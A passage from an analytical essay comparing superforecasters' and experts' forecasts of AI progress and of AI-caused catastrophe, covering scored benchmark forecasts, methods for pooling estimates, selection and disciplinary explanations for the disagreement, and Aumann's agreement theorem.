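| By 2100 | 2% | 10% | 5 |

FRI also asked the panel's economists for these probabilities, but its summary pools their answers with the other experts', so it does not show whether economists are less worried about catastrophe than computer scientists or policy researchers.

The XPT's medians for the same threshold by 2100 were 2.13% for superforecasters and 12% for AI experts, without assuming any particular speed of progress. A rough overall figure for LEAP's experts is between about 3% and 7%, assuming that the risk under moderate progress is between 2% and 10% and that the three scenarios are as likely as the AI specialists in the economic survey thought. That is above the figure for the XPT's superforecasters but below the one for its AI experts. LEAP's experts are a broader group, with many economists and policy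 researchers, so the lower figure does not show that AI specialists have become less worried.

Faster progress may not by itself explain the fivefold difference between the scenarios, because panellists may have considered that a world in which AI advances rapidly might also have weaker regulation or fiercer competition between countries. However, most of those who explained their answers thought that speed itself was dangerous, because it leaves less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt protective measures before anything killed a tenth of humanity.

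Weighting the answers may matter more here than in the early surveys, because so many of the people who joined had ties to effective altruism. FRI found that the weights made little difference in the first three surveys, but those had no questions about catastrophe. Haste may also be a problem, since concerned participants in the 2023 collaboration gave higher conditional estimates when they answered quickly.

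Experts also estimated the chance of a catastrophe from any cause. Assuming rapid AI progress, the median estimate by 2100 was 15%, compared with 10% for AI alone. The Forecasting Research Institute calculated AI's share of the total risk for each expert, and the median share was about 67% if progress was rapid and about 30% if it was slow. Experts with the highest shares argued that AI would be involved in almost any future disaster, while those with lower shares thought other dangers would remain serious without AI.

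Superforecasters were more pessimistic than experts about a much smaller disaster, giving a 70% chance that AI would cause an event killing at least 50 people or doing $100 billion of damage by 2050. Experts gave 62% and the public 35%. Panellists most often expected cyberattacks or errors in critical infrastructure. Someone can think such events are likely and still think AI is very unlikely to kill hundreds of millions of people.

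The panel also forecast the risk of democracies becoming authoritarian. Eight of the world's ten largest economies are democracies under the classification FRI used. The median expert gave a roughly 25% chance that at least two of these eight would become authoritarian by 2040 if AI progress is rapid. Panellists who expected this thought AI would make surveillance, censorship and repression easier.

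The tenth survey (16 June to 7 July 2026) asked the same panel about benefits. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that the median expert expected American life expectancy to reach 95 by 2100 if AI progress is rapid, or 85 if it is slow. Annual growth in advanced economies would reach 5% in 2050, with a one in ten chance of 10% or more, but life satisfaction would hardly change. The same person can reasonably give both these hopeful forecasts and the alarming ones from a month earlier, because a 10% chance of catastrophe by 2100 has little effect on a median forecast for life expectancy in that year.

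## What resolved forecasts say about whom to trust

It will be decades before anyone can score the forecasts of catastrophe by 2100, but the same forecasters also answered shorter-range questions, some of which have now resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute has scored the 38 XPT questions with known outcomes, which cover AI, renewable energy, carbon capture, nuclear weapons and bioweapons. Some of LEAP's early forecasts can now be checked too.

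### Better on AI, worse on climate

In three of the XPT's questions, participants forecast how well language models would do on standard tests: MATH, a set of competition math problems; MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects; and QuALITY, a test of understanding long passages. In a fourth, they forecast when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a standard AI systems reached in July 2025. The table gives the probability each group assigned to what happened.

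| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | 2.5 |

Superforecasters and experts both expected slower progress than occurred, and superforecasters were further off. But over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering on their own subjects were almost equally accurate. The accuracy of the XPT's best and worst groups differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance.

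Experts expected faster progress than superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50. It cost $7.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year. The median forecasts were 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. Many other questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen, so anyone who gave a low probability scored well on them.

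Such questions, where little changed, also explain why individual forecasters failed to beat two mechanical rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. Predicting no change is hard to beat when a quantity barely moves, though it would have done terribly on MATH. Participants did outperform a sample of the educated public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

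A reader interested only in AI can ignore the hydrogen forecasts and use the ratios in the table. Rapid improvement in language models produced all four outcomes, so they are not independent. Treating them as one piece of evidence, with the typical ratio, favours the experts by a factor of about 2.8. If they were independent, the ratios would multiply to about 65, and a reader who had trusted both groups equally would now trust the experts by 65 to one on AI progress. Even a factor of 2.8 is much stronger evidence than humanity's survival to 2100 would be, since that would favour the superforecasters by a factor of only 1.027. But it is evidence about who predicts AI's abilities well, which is a different subject from extinction.

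FRI compared short-run accuracy directly with estimates of long-term risk, and the correlations were all close to zero. This weakens the earlier hint from reciprocal scoring (the prizes for predicting other people's answers) that better forecasters give lower estimates. But FRI could have missed a modest link, because luck matters a lot over 38 questions. If luck accounted for half the variation in people's scores, a true correlation of 0.2 would show up as about 0.14 (0.2 × √0.5). With 169 people, the usual test cannot distinguish a correlation below about 0.15 from zero.

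### Forecasts of AI progress since 2021

In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned a forecasting contest on Hypermind. Its forecasters expected the best score on the MATH benchmark to be about 13% by the middle of 2022, but it was about 50%. One XPT team cited the contest, but the tournament's participants underestimated progress on MATH despite this warning.

LEAP's panellists began forecasting in 2025, when AI was far more capable, and many of them made the same mistake. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compares several of their forecasts with what happened. Todd, who writes about AI, joined the panel in August 2025. The coding forecast in the table comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

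| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026, higher than most panellists | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, competitive programming | Median expert: 14% in 2026, 33% by the end of 2030 | 33% soon after the survey closed in late 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
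| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% at the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic together | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, that AI experts did better but were still too slow, and that those who were too optimistic were mostly leaders of AI companies. Todd thinks someone who took a leader's "six months" to mean six to 18 months would have done well. This last judgment is the weakest part of the comparison. Leaders' public remarks rarely include probabilities, so no one can score them as LEAP scores its panellists, and Todd chose the six-to-18-month range after seeing the results. Leaders also know what their own companies are about to release.

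Todd's explanation for the errors is more useful than the ranking. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress of the previous year would last, so Todd often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one, and the new one continued. Todd also misjudged how benchmark scores rise. If a score climbs from 2% to 4% in one period, a forecaster who adds two points per period will predict 12% five periods after the 2% score. If the score is doubling, it will reach 64% by then. Extending the trend is therefore a good rule only if the forecaster has picked the right kind of trend.

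Forecasters do not always underestimate AI. In a survey described in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and AI scored 40.7%. The survey's forecasts for two software benchmarks were also fairly close. Its one large miss was a cybersecurity test, where the median was 20 points too low. Most forecasters also correctly expected no large effects on output or employment by now, and Todd agrees that there have been none.

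### The Millennium Prize forecasts

In August and September 2025, LEAP's median expert gave AI a 10% chance of solving or substantially helping to solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2027. The median forecasts for 2030 were 20.4% among experts and 20.5% among superforecasters. OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes solution less than a year after the survey closed, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed two months later.

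The proofs came much sooner than the typical panellist expected, but LEAP's question also requires the Clay Mathematics Institute, which runs the prize, to recognise the solution, as Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* explains. Clay's rules require publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance among mathematicians. A proof from September 2026 therefore cannot count before September 2028. Clay has recognised only one solution so far, to the Poincaré conjecture, seven years after publication. A similar delay would push the Navier–Stokes solution past LEAP's 2030 deadline too.

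Dan Mayland, the superforecaster in the interview, noticed the two-year rule and gave only 2% for 2027, then 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040. His 2% will score better than the median expert's 10%, even though AI solved a problem in time. He based his 40% for 2030 mostly on a January 2025 statement by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that a solution might be a year and a half away. A rival company produced one 20 months after that statement.

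According to the Forecasting Research Institute, many panellists with low forecasts cited the two-year rule, which remains a good reason. Others doubted that language models could produce the conceptual breakthroughs such problems require, or noted that mathematicians had solved only one of the seven in 25 years. The proofs refute the argument about breakthroughs and show that the slow human record was a poor guide to AI. A score based only on the final numbers cannot distinguish people who understood the rules from people who underestimated AI.

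Forecasts of the proof itself were no better. Todd reports that more than 1,000 AI researchers surveyed by AI Impacts in December 2024 gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a long-standing problem of this kind. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, recalls that in the summer of 2026 leading human and AI forecasters still gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium problem that year.

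The proofs barely help in choosing between experts and superforecasters, because the two groups gave almost the same probability. They do add to the credibility of individual panellists who gave high probabilities.

### AI as a rival forecaster

LEAP's fifth survey asked when AI would beat superforecasters on ForecastBench, FRI's test of forecasting accuracy. The median forecasts were 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2033 for the public, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*. On this question, the superforecasters expected the fastest progress and were closest to the outcome.

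Several AI systems were statistically tied with superforecasters by July 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The best one, from the company Cassi AI, was also the first to rank above the superforecasters' median on questions taken from prediction platforms. AI has not yet clearly beaten the superforecasters, but even if it does not do so until 2027, the superforecasters' predicted date will still be the closest of the three.

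Linear extrapolation was more accurate than any of the groups. In October 2025, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger reported in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that the best model had a Brier score of 0.101, compared with 0.081 for superforecasters (lower is better). If the trend continued, models would match superforecasters in late 2026. The forecaster Nate Silver had predicted that this would take 10 to 15 years, and the economist Tyler Cowen had predicted one or two.

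Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects that ForecastBench favours machines. FRI last collected superforecasters' answers in 2024, so it has to compare people and AI on different questions by adjusting for difficulty. Many questions also reward looking up data, and with new systems entering every two weeks, one may eventually score well by luck. Many superforecasters who expected an early AI win gave these same reasons. Their accurate date may therefore reflect a careful reading of the test, as with Mayland and the two-year rule, more than special insight into AI. Good Judgment adds in *Not So Fast* that systems may just be copying prediction markets, since forecasts from an earlier model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with market prices.

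Contests on the forecasting site Metaculus avoid the problem of old human answers, because people and AI systems forecast the same questions at the same time. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares a team of the ten best AI systems with ten professional forecasters. The AI team trailed by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025, by 1.25 in spring 2026 and by 0.26 that summer. The last two gaps are small enough to be due to chance. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual AI system.

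Results from the Metaculus Cup, a separate seasonal contest, are similar. People took the first two places in the spring and an AI came third, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. De Neufville (2026) found in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that AI systems held five of the top ten places in August. De Neufville, who works with one of the competing companies, had written a year earlier that language models could not match the best human forecasters.

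These AI systems have succeeded on questions that close within months, which is not enough to settle the argument about AI risk. Alexander points out that they, too, have underestimated AI progress. About a year before Alexander wrote, FRI found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. How likely extinction would be if advanced AI arrived is a conditional question, and nobody can check the answer for decades.

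### From missed progress to missed danger

If superforecasters expected AI to improve too slowly, they may also have set the risk of extinction too low. Their own answers support this up to a point. In the survey after the XPT, they gave artificial general intelligence a 13% chance of arriving by 2070, and they put extinction by 2100 at 1% if it did and 0.225% overall. Those figures imply a risk of about 0.11% if it did not arrive:

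(0.225 − 0.13 × 1) / 0.87 ≈ 0.11

If recent progress persuades a typical superforecaster to raise the 13% to 60%, the overall risk becomes 0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 0.11%, or about 0.64%, nearly three times as high. The sum is rough because it combines medians from separate questions, but it shows that a superforecaster who now expects an earlier date and leaves the risk estimate unchanged needs to explain why.

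Superforecasters tend to start from how often something has happened before and expect the world to keep changing slowly. This approach worked well for their forecasts about hydrogen but poorly for those about AI. Their low estimates of extinction risk rest partly on the same approach, so its failure on one question about AI is some reason to trust it less on another.

But more accurate AI timelines alone would not bring superforecasters to the experts' position. Their answers imply a risk of only 1% if artificial general intelligence arrives by 2070, while the AI experts gave 6% on the same assumption. The remaining disagreement is about what such AI would do and how people would respond. Benchmark scores give the skeptics in the 2023 collaboration even less reason to change their views, because they already expected powerful AI this century.

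The experts also underestimated progress, though by less. If underestimating progress always meant underestimating danger, their 3% would be too low as well, and the argument would raise both figures without showing which group to believe. People who expect rapid change are also sometimes wrong, as the experts were in their greater optimism about climate technology.

The available evidence is also lopsided, because questions about benchmarks resolve sooner than questions about AI's effects on the world. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, name the lack of resolved forecasts as one of the field's main weaknesses, and note that leading benchmarks often reach their ceiling within two years of release. Mayland thinks AI's abilities build up quickly but are put to use slowly. He expected self-driving cars to provide 2.2% of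 American ride-hailing trips in 2027, whereas the median expert expected 7.3%. The actual share will test superforecasters' doubts about deployment, which matter more to their case than their doubts about AI's mathematical ability.

The next large group of XPT questions closes in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. A no would favour the superforecasters by only about 1.09 to one (0.99 / 0.91). A yes would favour the experts by nine to one, though even that would mainly be evidence about timing.

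### Combining the two estimates

A reader who cannot decide between the XPT's two medians for extinction from AI by 2100 can combine them. The simplest way is to take the arithmetic mean:

(0.38% + 3%) / 2 = 1.69%

The alternative is to take the geometric mean of the odds, as FRI did to combine Blake's and Yael's probabilities. The superforecasters' odds are 0.00381 and the experts' are 0.0309, which gives a combined probability of about 1.1%.

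The choice between the arithmetic and geometric mean depends on how the reader interprets the two groups' estimates. If only one group is right, and each is equally likely to be, the arithmetic mean gives the correct probability. If both are making noisy estimates of the same quantity, and are as likely to overestimate it by some factor as to underestimate it by that factor, the geometric mean makes more sense. The two means would differ far more if superforecasters had said 0.00038%, because the arithmetic mean would fall only slightly, to 1.5%, while the geometric mean would fall to 0.034%. The arithmetic mean seems the better choice for this dispute because the groups have such different pictures of what AI would do.

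On the XPT's short-run questions, taking the median of participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation over a typical individual. Pooling helps because individual errors partly cancel when some people guess too high and others too low. The pooled forecasts also did somewhat better than predicting no change, though the evidence is weak, and they did not beat extending the trend. The 0.38% and the 3% are already medians of many people's answers, so combining them should bring a smaller gain.

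Under the Brier score, the gain from averaging any two probabilities *a* and *b* is exact. The average of the two separate scores exceeds the score of their mean by

(*a* − *b*)² / 4

whatever happens. Averaging therefore always does at least as well as picking one group by tossing a coin, but it can do worse than picking the better group. It also cannot remove an error that both groups share. On the XPT's four AI outcomes, the groups' average probabilities of 9.7% and 24.6% combine to about 17%, which is still low for things that all happened.

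A reader who thinks the AI results should count can give the experts more weight. In the table, those weights come from the two factors calculated earlier, 2.8 and 65.

| How much the four AI outcomes count | Weight on experts | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 50% | 1.7% | 1.1% |
| As one piece of evidence | 74% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| As four independent pieces | 98% | 3.0% | 2.9% |

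The last row gives almost no weight to the superforecasters, and it assumes that skill at predicting test scores carries over fully to predicting extinction. The XPT's near-zero correlations give no reason to believe that. The middle row makes the same assumption but uses the benchmark results more sensibly. All six figures are above 1%, so someone who wants to keep every risk below that level would worry about AI under any of these weightings.

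## How much of the gap comes from disciplinary background

Differences between groups do not show how disciplinary training affects estimates of AI risk, because no study has assigned people to disciplines. Participants were economists, computer scientists or keen forecasters before they took part, and some may have chosen their work because of what they already believed. Someone who fears AI at twenty might study AI safety for that reason, and might give a high estimate at forty even if the studying had no effect.

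Group membership is a poor proxy for discipline. Superforecasters may have trained in any field, and the two sides of the 2023 collaboration were divided by opinion rather than profession. Only LEAP asked economists about catastrophe, and FRI's summary does not report their answers separately.

The gaps are largest in the studies where recruitment favoured people with strong opinions. The medians differed by a factor of 167 in the collaboration and by a factor of eight in the XPT, whose experts volunteered for four months of debate about human extinction. The professions hardly differed in LEAP, which recruited more broadly. This pattern would be surprising if training were the main cause of the gaps. But the questions also differed between studies. LEAP's comparison of professions covered AI's progress and uses, and the XPT's participants also disagreed less about those topics than about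 extinction.

### Who joined and who stayed

About 42% of the XPT's experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, according to figures from the tournament's report that a reader quoted in a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement. In the year before the tournament, 44% of the experts had worked for more than 200 hours on causes related to existential risk, compared with 11% of the superforecasters. The experts were therefore unusually involved in preventing disasters, and a random sample of AI researchers might have given lower estimates.

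Selection may also have made the measured gap smaller than the true one. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger suggests that the most worried experts may have been too busy trying to reduce the risks to join. Three superforecasters told Karger they were declining because they thought the experts were wrong about the danger. If many others stayed away for the same reasons, the XPT missed some of the highest expert estimates and some of the lowest superforecaster estimates.

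Experts were also much more likely to drop out, with 51% leaving early compared with 19% of superforecasters. Dropouts affect the measurement of changes of opinion more than the final medians. The median for extinction by 2100 includes forecasts from 29 of the roughly 30 AI experts FRI recruited, so it must include many who later left. Karger thinks those who left would probably not have changed their forecasts much if they had stayed.

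A commenter on the announcement thought the dropout rates hinted at a difference in personality. Superforecasters already spend their spare time on forecasting tournaments, but for an expert, joining one is an unusual choice. The experts who join may therefore be unusually open to unconventional ideas, including the idea that AI could end humanity this century. This is still a guess, which the commenter proposed testing by giving everyone a personality test and recruiting a comparison group of academics who work on unrelated subjects.

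### Membership of a community

Selection would make the XPT's experts unrepresentative of their field. Belonging to a community could also change people's beliefs, because friends and colleagues discuss the same arguments and repeat the same numbers.

The difference in meetup attendance is large enough that community membership could in principle account for the whole gap. Suppose that every attendee gave a higher estimate than every non-attendee, and that non-attendees had the same distribution of estimates in both groups. Non-attendees would then make up the bottom 58% of the experts' ranking, so the experts' median would be at the 86th percentile of non-attendees' estimates (50/58). Among superforecasters, non-attendees would make up the bottom 91%, so the median would be at the 55th percentile (50/91).

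The two medians would match those reported if the 55th percentile of non-attenders' estimates were 0.38% and the 86th percentile were 3%. That spread is believable, since the skeptics' estimates in the 2023 collaboration ranged from one in a billion to 3%. But the assumptions are extreme, and the 42% figure covers experts in every field, not just AI. People may also attend meetups because they are already worried.

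The 2023 AI Impacts survey suggests that ties to the effective altruism community do not explain the whole gap. AI Impacts did not recruit respondents through that community, yet the median researcher gave extinction or permanent disempowerment a 5% chance.

The other comparison is on nuclear war, where Toby Ord, whose book is widely read among effective altruists, put the existential risk at 0.1% by 2120. The XPT's nuclear experts gave extinction alone a 0.55% chance by 2100. If they had been repeating their community's numbers, their answer should have been closer to Ord's. This is weak evidence, because there were only about ten nuclear specialists and they may have had fewer ties to effective altruism than the AI experts.

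### Beliefs about when advanced AI arrives

AI experts expect advanced AI sooner than the XPT's superforecasters did, which leaves more of the century for something to go wrong. The table uses Hadshar's medians from the post-tournament survey to show how much this matters. The last column, added here, measures the gap on a logarithmic scale, where every doubling counts equally.

| Assumption and deadline for extinction | Superforecasters | AI experts | Ratio | Difference in points | Share of original gap left |
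|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No assumption, by 2100 | 0.225% | 2% | 8.9 | 1.8 | 100% |
| AGI by 2070, extinction by 2100 | 1% | 6% | 6 | 5 | 82% |
| AGI by 2070, extinction by 2200 | 3% | 7% | 2.3 | 4 | 39% |
| 15% growth in a year by 2070, extinction by 2100 | 1% | 3% | 3 | 2 | 50% |
| 15% growth in a year by 2070, extinction by 2200 | 3% | 5% | 1.7 | 2 | 23% |

Differences over when AGI will arrive explain only a small part of the disagreement. Assuming that it arrives by 2070 removes only about a fifth of the gap on the logarithmic scale, and nearly triples the gap in percentage points. Differences over when the consequences will occur matter more. When the deadline moved from 2100 to 2200, the superforecasters tripled their estimate, while the experts raised theirs only from 6% to 7%. The skeptics in the 2023 collaboration likewise expected most of the danger after 2100.

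The comparison is less certain because the questions were worded differently. The tournament asked about extinction caused by AI, while the later survey asked respondents to assume AGI and then give the probability of "human extinction", without naming a cause. In the tournament, the medians for extinction from *any* cause by 2100 were 1% for superforecasters and 6% for experts across all fields, the same as the survey's figures assuming AGI. Most survey respondents probably had AI in mind, since the question was about AGI. But some of the rise from 0.225% to 1%, and some of the narrowing of the gap from ninefold to sixfold, may have come from respondents including other causes.

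The groups also made similar forecasts about what drives AI progress. *XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs* compares both groups' forecasts of growth in AI training spending with those of Epoch AI, a research organization.

| | Yearly growth in spending | Growth over ten years at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 6.4% to 11% | 1.9 to 2.8 times |
| XPT experts, all fields | 5.7% to 19.5% | 1.7 to 5.9 times |
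| Epoch AI | 34% to 91.4% | 19 to 660 times |

The experts' range overlaps the superforecasters' almost completely, and both are far below Epoch AI's. In a shorter-term forecast, superforecasters expected the most expensive training run by 2024 to cost $35 million, and AI experts expected about $65 million. Karger judged during 2024 that both figures would prove too low. FRI also compared the third of participants most worried about AI with the third least worried. The two groups disagreed about extinction, but their short-run forecasts differed little.

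### A tendency to give high or low estimates

Some people may give high estimates for every kind of disaster, which would help explain why the Forecasting Research Institute found that the XPT's forecasts for AI, nuclear and biological risk were highly correlated.

Combining two groups can produce part of such a correlation. Suppose experts' estimates are eight times the superforecasters' for both AI and nuclear war, but within each group, people's estimates for the two subjects are uncorrelated. If estimates typically differ from their group's average by a factor of ten, the combined groups show a correlation of about 0.17. That is too weak to be called high, so individuals probably do differ in their general level of concern.

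The more concerned people may be temperamentally gloomy, or they may have a considered belief that the world is fragile. Karger suggests testing for this belief by asking how close the world came to nuclear catastrophe during the Cold War. Someone who thinks it was very close may also doubt that governments will handle AI well. Karger says we can't tell from the XPT's results whether people are being pessimistic or correctly believe that the risks are linked.

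However, general pessimism does not fit three other results. Experts and superforecasters gave almost the same probability of extinction from natural causes such as asteroids. Karger and colleagues report that the strongest believers in AI risk gave particularly extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. In the 2023 collaboration, the concerned group thought that if powerful AI was developed and humanity survived, people would probably be flourishing by 2100, whereas the skeptics expected lower well-being. The concerned group expected AI to have larger effects, both good and bad.

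A belief that institutions are fragile fits these results better. It could raise estimates of the risks from AI, nuclear war and engineered diseases all at once, but it would not affect forecasts about asteroids, which depend little on politics. An economist or a computer scientist could hold this belief, so it does not obviously come from either discipline.

### Differences inside each group

If discipline were the main influence, people in the same group should mostly agree. One way to test this is to look at the XPT participants who best predicted other people's answers. The table uses Hadshar's figures to compare median estimates of the probability of extinction from AI.

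| How many times higher is the median of ... | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All AI experts than all superforecasters | 200 | 37 | 7.9 |
| All AI experts than the top-scoring fifth of AI experts | 67 | 14 | 12.5 |
| All superforecasters than the top-scoring fifth of superforecasters | 1 | 15 | 4.3 |

The difference among the experts is larger than the difference between experts and superforecasters for 2100, but smaller for 2030 and 2050. Only the 2100 comparison therefore suggests that individual variation matters more than disciplinary background.

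The top fifth of AI experts was also only five people, so the exact factor of 12.5 means little. If six of the 29 experts gave 0.24% or less, five experts picked at random would include at least three of those six about one time in 20, and their median would then be 0.24% or less. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation under that assumption. The scoring may also have favoured people with low estimates.

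Other studies that don't rely on this score also found wide variation within groups. For example, LEAP's panellists disagreed far more within professions than between them.

### What public opponents disagree about

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) examines what divides people who argue about AI in public. It analyses interviews from almost every episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast between April 2018 and March 2026. The podcast features many prominent researchers and technology executives. Two language models summarised what each guest said about AI's risks and broke it into conclusions and the premises behind them. A third model compared the two versions and produced the final one.

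The researchers found 209 conclusions about existential risk, 87 of them optimistic and 106 pessimistic. They paired each optimistic argument with each pessimistic one, except when both came from the same speaker, and had the models identify where the arguments conflicted. They then separated root disagreements from those that would disappear if a root disagreement were resolved. In LEAP's terms, the study covers reasons rather than forecasts, because nobody had to give a probability.

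| Type of premise | Expected share, from how often it appears | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Causes: what leads to what | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Present or past facts | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Values | 16.6% | 11.1% |

Differences in definitions accounted for the small remainder of the disagreement. In one pair, Yann LeCun, an optimist, and Roman Yampolskiy, a pessimist, are both computer scientists who treat extinction as unacceptable. They disagree about whether AI's abilities will grow slowly enough for safety measures to keep up, and about whether people could recover from a serious failure. LeCun expects many good AI systems to keep a bad one in check, while Yampolskiy thinks there would be no second chance.

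Values may matter more than these percentages suggest, because speakers often leave them unstated. The models had to infer 42.5% of the value premises from the rest of the argument. Two human reviewers accepted 196 of 200 extracted arguments without reservation, which is good evidence that the models extracted arguments accurately but does not show whether they classified disagreements correctly. Podcast guests are also chosen partly because they have interesting opinions.

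The method did detect more disagreement over values where one would expect it, in arguments about whether AI companions can replace human relationships. Values accounted for about a third of those disagreements. Koçak and colleagues also note that FRI's collaboration reached a similar conclusion about AI risk through months of direct discussion.

These results are compatible with discipline having a strong influence. Economists study how technology affects growth, and computer scientists study how AI systems behave, so their training could easily lead them to different beliefs about causes. *Why They Disagree* compares optimists with pessimists, and people in the same discipline can fall into either group, as the computer scientists LeCun and Yampolskiy do.

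### Whether discipline is more than a label

The best argument that disciplinary background contributes to the gap is that economists and superforecasters both rely on past rates of change. Economists learn to explain why growth has stayed fairly steady through earlier inventions, and superforecasters succeed partly by asking how often something has happened before. Both habits make a sudden break with the past look unlikely. In the XPT, superforecasters thought explosive economic growth far less likely than AI experts did. A difference in method would also fit the fact that the two groups agreed about asteroids, for which the historical record is good.

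It is hard to tell whether training produced this habit of expecting little change. People who have it do well on most short-range questions, so forecasting contests may have selected superforecasters who already thought this way. The habit is also not limited to superforecasters and economists. The XPT's experts also expected spending on AI to grow slowly, and AI specialists in the economic survey forecast the same 2.5% growth for 2025–2029 as economists did.

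Economists also disagreed with one another about AI's effects in that survey. In Field's survey, AI safety researchers were much more worried than other AI researchers with similar technical knowledge. The forecasting group Samotsvety, whose members have excellent records, gave AI takeover a 25% chance. In each case, people with similar skills or training reached very different conclusions.

The professions gave similar forecasts of AI's progress and economic effects, which suggests that disciplinary background explains little of how people forecast them. Its effect on forecasts of catastrophe is still unclear. The gap in the XPT could come from training, from recruiting experts already committed to reducing existential risk, or from both, and the tournament's figures do not separate these causes. Disagreements about when AGI will arrive seem to explain only about a fifth of that gap. A general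 belief that the world is fragile may explain more, but FRI would need to measure that belief separately to find out.

### A study that could separate the explanations

Karger would like a future study to start with about 2,000 people chosen by a fixed rule, to make it possible to compare those who took part with those who did not. Researchers could recruit people with and without ties to effective altruism from each profession, economics and AI research. If the ties mattered more than the profession, economists with ties would answer more like AI researchers with ties than like economists without ties.

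Before mentioning AI, the researchers could ask about the Cold War, asteroids and rare accidents with known frequencies. The answers would show how fragile respondents think civilization is and who tends to overestimate small probabilities. Everyone would then give two estimates of the chance that AI causes extinction, first with no assumption about when AGI arrives and then with the same arrival date for all.

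Since researchers can't randomly assign people to disciplines, they could instead randomly assign participants a forecasting method. Half could learn to start from past rates of change, and the other half to build an explanation of how AI might cause harm or fail to. If the two groups then gave very different estimates, that would suggest the kinds of methods disciplines teach could produce a gap. To test whether actual disciplinary training produces one, researchers could also survey doctoral students in different fields when they begin and again when they graduate. Differences between fields that were already present at the start would suggest selection rather than training.

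Such a study would need many more people than the XPT. If estimates within a group typically differ from its average by a factor of ten, reliably detecting a twofold difference between two groups requires about 175 people in each. Finding that many economists with ties to effective altruism might be especially hard.

As an easier step, FRI could now publish LEAP's catastrophe forecasts by profession. If as many economists and computer scientists answered as were on the panel at its launch, with the same spread of opinions, the comparison would reliably detect a threefold difference and should easily detect one as large as the XPT's.

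## Why discussion barely changed the estimates

In the XPT's 2023 report, Karger called the failure to converge the "most puzzling scientific question" raised by the tournament. Participants could win money by persuading one another, and they wrote millions of words over four months. Some theories of rational belief imply that their estimates should have ended up much closer together.

### Aumann's theorem

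The best known of these theories is a theorem that the economist Robert Aumann proved in 1976. It applies to two people who start with the same prior, meaning the same probabilities before either has any private evidence, and then learn different things. If their new estimates of an event are common knowledge, those estimates must be equal. Common knowledge means that each person knows both estimates, knows that the other knows them, knows that the other knows this, and so on without end.

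Suppose Ada and Ben both start by giving an event a 10% chance, or odds of 1 to 9. Ada finds evidence that is nine times likelier if the event is coming than if it is not, and moves to 50%. Ben finds evidence three times likelier if the event is *not* coming, and moves to 3.6%. They tell each other only these two numbers. Since each knows where the other started, each can work out how strong the other's evidence was. If the two pieces of evidence are independent, both people now reach odds of

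1/9 × 9 × 1/3 = 1/3

which is a probability of 25%. In 1982 the economists John Geanakoplos and Heraklis Polemarchakis extended the result to conversations. People who share a prior, and could have learned only a limited number of things, will agree after enough rounds of announcing their revised estimates.

FRI's participants did not meet these conditions. In the 2023 collaboration, the skeptics started from the slow pace of past change and the concerned group started from the fate of large mammals after humans arrived, so the two groups probably had no common prior. If Ada had started at 25% and Ben at 0.1%, sharing all their evidence and agreeing on its strength would have multiplied both people's odds by the same number, so Ada's odds would still have been 333 times Ben's.

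Estimates were not common knowledge in the XPT either, since some participants badly misjudged what others thought. The collaboration came closer, because its 22 members could read one another's numbers and reasons. But the theorem also assumes perfect reasoners, who cannot learn from an argument because they have already drawn every conclusion that follows from what they know. Real people do learn from arguments, which were most of what FRI's participants had to exchange, and the theorem gives no rule for how far an argument should move them.

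### Whether opponents count as equals

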